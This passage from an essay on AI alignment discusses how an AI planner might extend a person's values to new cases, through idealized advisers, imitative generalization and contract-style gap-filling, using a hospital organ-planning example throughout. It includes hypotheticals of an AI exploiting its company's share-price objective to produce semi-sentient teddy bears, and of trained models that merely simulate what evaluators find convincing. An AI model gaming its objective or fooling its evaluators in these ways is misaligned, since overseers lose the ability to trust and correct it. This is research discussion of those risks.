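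Small errors can add up along such a chain. If each daily handover has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going seriously wrong, the chance of avoiding such an error is 69 per cent over a year and under 3 per cent over ten years. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

Deliberate influence is harder to dismiss. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a brilliant marketer who designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to devote himself to making paperclips five years later, though no single day along the way looks wrong. They suggest comparing the many futures that looked equally good to the viewer beforehand, most of which contain other advertisements. In almost all of them he thinks a world full of paperclips is bad, so the AI should distrust a future in which he thinks otherwise.

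But an unusual conclusion can also be the sound one. Suppose small changes in the air's composition slowly drove people mad. Most possible atmospheres would then lead to madness, and the sane conclusions would be the unusual ones, reached in the air people have always breathed. Christiano and colleagues therefore allow an exception for conditions close to those that humans are adapted to. This is sensible for air, but a doctor reasoning with a greatly enlarged memory may not be close to any such conditions.

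### Imitative generalization

An alternative is to work out a better model for people to reason with. This is the aim of imitative generalization, which Christiano and colleagues examine as a possible source of training labels for the diamond vault. It searches for the change z to the human's model that maximizes

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P_H(z) is how plausible people find the change. The second term measures how well people who adopted the change would predict each outcome yᵢ from the earlier events and actions xᵢ. A neural network learns to imitate those predictions, so the search can run without asking people about every candidate change. People can then use the best change found, with help from AI assistants, to judge what happened in the vault.

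The method is meant to give people knowledge that ordinary science might find too slowly. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why. If people could adopt the best model that training can find, they would not have to wait for the explanation.

The search rewards plausibility and good predictions, but neither requires the new model to keep the concepts "diamond" or "robber". Suppose one change keeps these concepts, while another discards them and predicts each video 0.1 bits better, but people find it 60 bits less plausible. After 500 videos the second change has gained only 50 bits, so the first still scores higher. After 1,000 videos the second has gained 100 bits and scores higher. More data can therefore favour the model that people can't use to answer their questions. Christiano and colleagues add that the new model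 might keep the old words but change their meanings, which could be worse if nobody noticed.

A doctor whose new concepts were not connected to her old ones could predict every reading on a patient's monitor and still be unable to say whether the patient had recovered. Recovery is what she values, so she would be unable to apply her values using the new model. Better concepts extend human values to more states only if they remain connected to the old concepts.

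Losing a concept does not always matter. People once explained disease by miasma, a kind of bad air. A model that explains disease by viruses instead leaves some old questions about miasma without clear answers, but people can still tell who is ill. Christiano and colleagues would not count this as a serious failure, because the concept of miasma was never precise enough to give definite answers.

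They also don't think the problem is hopeless. Suppose aliens gave us the code that simulates our universe. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code through science, but once we had it, we might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years. The right match might seem obvious once we found it. But nobody has described how to recognize the right match for an arbitrary model, and a simple search for one may return a human simulator. Imitative generalization therefore still needs the concept map it was supposed to help find.

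### The living teddy bears

People may also have no settled view of a state that they can describe well. In an example from alignment research, an AI runs a company and has learned from past decisions that raised or lowered the company's share price. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as assistants and companions, and distributes prototypes at the annual shareholders' meeting. The AI has planned what happens next. The public objects, the government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders now own the only such bears in the world, which bring them status, listen to their troubles and manage their online accounts.

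The plan breaks the link between benefiting shareholders and raising the share price. This is surprising but manageable, because one can try to compare what the bears are worth to their owners with the money those owners lost. It is harder to decide whether anyone should make such bears. Most people have never considered it, and would want to know whether the bears can suffer and what they want. They might compare the bears to pets, servants or tissue in a laboratory, and their verdict might depend on which comparison came to mind first.

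More information would help, but there may be no existing verdict to discover. In favour of idealization, people often handle such cases without reaching absurd conclusions. Few would decide that the AI should have falsified the share price. An idealized judgement might therefore rule out many bad plans while leaving this one open.

Yudkowsky's proposal would treat the disagreement as "spread" and keep options open. This works better before the company makes any bears, because if the bears can suffer, it may be wrong either to make more of them or to destroy those that exist.

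### Whether one adviser can compare every life

Critics of ideal-adviser theories question whether such an adviser could exist even in principle. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single person could fully appreciate every life she might lead. For someone who has only ever known a traditional Amish community, part of the experience of living there is not knowing the alternatives. An adviser who remembers many other lives cannot have that experience. She could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why anyone should trust her reaction to so many memories at once.

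Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty about character. People understand a life partly through their own traits, so a sociable person and a solitary one will appreciate different things about a year alone at sea. An adviser with only one character will miss some of these things. An adviser who could take on every character may have no stable point of view from which to compare lives. She may also be so unlike the original person that her preferences no longer show what is good for him.

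The medical planner needs less than this, because its adviser has to compare only a few lives. A patient who has lived with his own organ and later with a mostly synthetic one would be well placed to compare them, but he may have adapted, and rate his new life highly because he no longer misses what he lost. Some people would call this a better understanding of the synthetic organ, and others a change in his standards. Asking several patients would show how much their judgments vary, but somebody would still have to decide how to combine them.

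### Several equally good idealizations

The result may also depend on the order of the improvements. Suppose the doctor ends with U1 after studying patients who have returned to work and then reading essays about bodily identity. If she had read the essays first, she would know the same facts but would have ended with U2.

It is also unclear which experiences should count as improvements. A novel might contain no false statements or errors of logic but reliably turn altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard reading it as brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had improved her understanding. A machine that produces intense pleasure raises the same problem if everyone who uses it comes to regard time in the machine as the highest good.

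There are several ways to choose a procedure, and each has a weakness:

- One could rely on facts alone and require full information. But if the doctor's values conflict, full information may not determine which should give way.
- One could use the procedure she prefers today. But she may be torn between procedures, or prefer one that prevents her from ever discovering an error.
- One could use the procedure that her improved self would prefer. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. A person whom somebody has successfully brainwashed may also endorse the process that changed her.

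Adding checks has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of the doctor think for a thousand years, one can always ask what a hundred copies would conclude after a million years.

The most hopeful reply is that many reasonable procedures may converge. Even if they do not, they may still agree about a great deal. For example, it would be very surprising if many improved versions of the doctor wanted her to eat as many bricks as possible. A planner can treat each reasonable idealization as a candidate extension and act where the candidates agree. It also has a reason to drop candidates that no reasonable idealization supports, so if none would give plan C's patient a 0, U4 need not block plan C.

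Agreement among idealizations is better evidence than agreement among arbitrary value functions, because each idealization starts from the doctor's actual judgements. But the planner still has to decide which idealization procedures are reasonable. If half of the reasonable ones yield U1 and half yield U2, plan B has no single idealized value, and knowing more about each procedure will not produce one.

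### Authority over the actual person

Even if idealizing someone's values gave a unique result, that person might not have to accept it. Imagine that someone's fully informed self has a brain the size of a galaxy, and its ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that reflect light in complex patterns. It cannot explain their appeal, except that they are a little like happiness, and it says they are probably not conscious in any ordinary sense. The person could instead create a world of happy puppies. If value is defined as whatever the person's idealized self would want, choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

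He might reasonably reject this. He knows that he would want the machines after certain changes, but he can ask whether those changes would improve him. If he learned that an apparently ideal process would make him cruel, he could reject both the process and the values it produced. People with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to what they would conclude after such a process than people who are still unsure what they value.

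One reply is to treat the idealized self as an adviser without final authority. A person could trust a version of himself who had more facts and a few more years to think, but grow more cautious as later versions became harder to understand. Yudkowsky's measure of distance fits this approach. He says that someone helping another person should not go beyond conclusions that person would readily accept once they were explained. He thinks AIs need different precautions, partly because a genie that merely warned Fred and then carried out his fatal wish would not be helping him.

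In medicine, respect for consent already limits what an idealized judgement can justify. A hospital may try to persuade a competent patient that he would welcome an operation if he understood it better, but it may not operate against his will on the grounds that an AI predicts an idealized version of him would consent.

### Filling gaps in contracts

Law offers a more modest kind of idealization. No contract covers every event, so when something unexpected happens, a court may ask what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought of it. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the reward that designers give an AI to an incomplete contract. A robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room may have no instruction about a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if his contract didn't mention it, because he knows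 what his employer would want and what custom and law expect.

The court takes the parties as they were, no wiser or kinder, and asks how they would have dealt with one missing case given the purposes they already had. For plan C, the planner could ask what the doctor would have said if somebody had mentioned a synthetic fraction of 0.3 when the hospital set the task. The planner may be able to answer this well from her approval of 0.2 and her reasons for it.

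They may not provide one for plan B. In such cases, courts may find a contract too vague to enforce, and English courts can treat a contract as ended if an unforeseen event makes performance radically different from what the parties agreed to. The planner's equivalent is to stop and use its fallback.

Courts also sometimes depart from the term that the parties would have wanted and choose a default that a better-informed party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to reveal what it knows. Designers could similarly make a planner reject every plan with m above 0.2 unless the planner first discloses the synthetic fraction and obtains consent. The patient could then object before the operation, which matters because an operation, unlike a court's decision, cannot be appealed afterwards.

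### Estimating the improved verdict

Suppose an agreed idealization would give plan B a 9 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. Plan B's expected value is then 9p, so it beats plan A only if p exceeds 2/3. If the same idealization would give plan C an 8, then B is the best of the three plans only if p exceeds 8/9.

To estimate p, the planner needs an exact description of the idealization, a model of how the doctor's judgements would change under it, and some way to test that model. Engineers could partly test the model by giving the planner doctors' opinions from before a new treatment was introduced and asking it to predict their opinions decades later.

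Suppose that in 16 of 20 comparable cases, early doubts gave way to full acceptance. If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, the estimate of p is (16 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 0.77. This is above 2/3, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. The sample must also include treatments that doctors once accepted and later rejected, such as lobotomy. Even then, later opinion is only a rough stand-in for improved opinion, because people may accept a treatment out of habit or under commercial pressure.

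The planner could instead simulate the doctor's deliberation many times. If 800 of 1,000 simulations ended at 9, the sampling error would be about 1.3 percentage points, but any mistake in the model of the doctor would affect every simulation. What the 0.8 means also depends on why the simulations differ. If only one of them follows the correct procedure and the planner does not know which, 0.8 can be a probability. If all 1,000 are equally good ways to improve her, 0.8 is only the share that favour plan B, because there is no single correct verdict to estimate.

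Recent work on AI gives reasons for caution about such predictions. Friedl and colleagues' theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator. Evaluators who cannot check what an improved doctor would conclude may reward a prediction because it sounds right to them today. Liu and colleagues could predict only part of how training on one familiar value affected others, even though they could inspect the models' internal activity. People may change more predictably than these models, but nobody can inspect a doctor's values as closely.

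Short idealizations are easier to test. The planner could predict how the doctor's opinion will change after a week with the evidence, give her that week, and check the prediction. Several accurate predictions would support its account of how she reasons about synthetic organs. They would be weaker evidence about a version of her with a different character or with concepts that nobody has yet.

### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

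Idealization does not limit how bad the outcome can be if the planner predicts the verdict wrongly. The required confidence also rises with the possible harm. If a bad plan B were worth −1,000 instead of 0, p would have to exceed 99.7 per cent. It is much safer for the planner to use the predicted verdict only to rule out plans. The worst outcome is then no worse than under the planner's other rules, as long as a covered plan remains.

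However, idealization can recover all 3 points of organ function that the planner would lose by refusing to consider plan B. It can also answer many questions without taking the doctor's time, though simulating years of deliberation may take a lot of computing. A planner that uses the verdict only as a veto loses this advantage, because it still needs approval for plan B from another source.

This option aims more directly than any other at what the human would endorse. An AI built in ancient Greece to pursue its makers' values as they stood might have spent the following centuries arranging glorious deaths in battle. An AI that idealized those values might have let them improve. But an improved doctor may endorse something quite different from what the actual doctor meant by organ function. If the improvement is small, such as telling her how plan B's patients fare, the planner can explain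 the verdict to her and she can say whether she accepts it. If her character or concepts change a lot, she may be unable to tell whether the verdict still reflects her own view.
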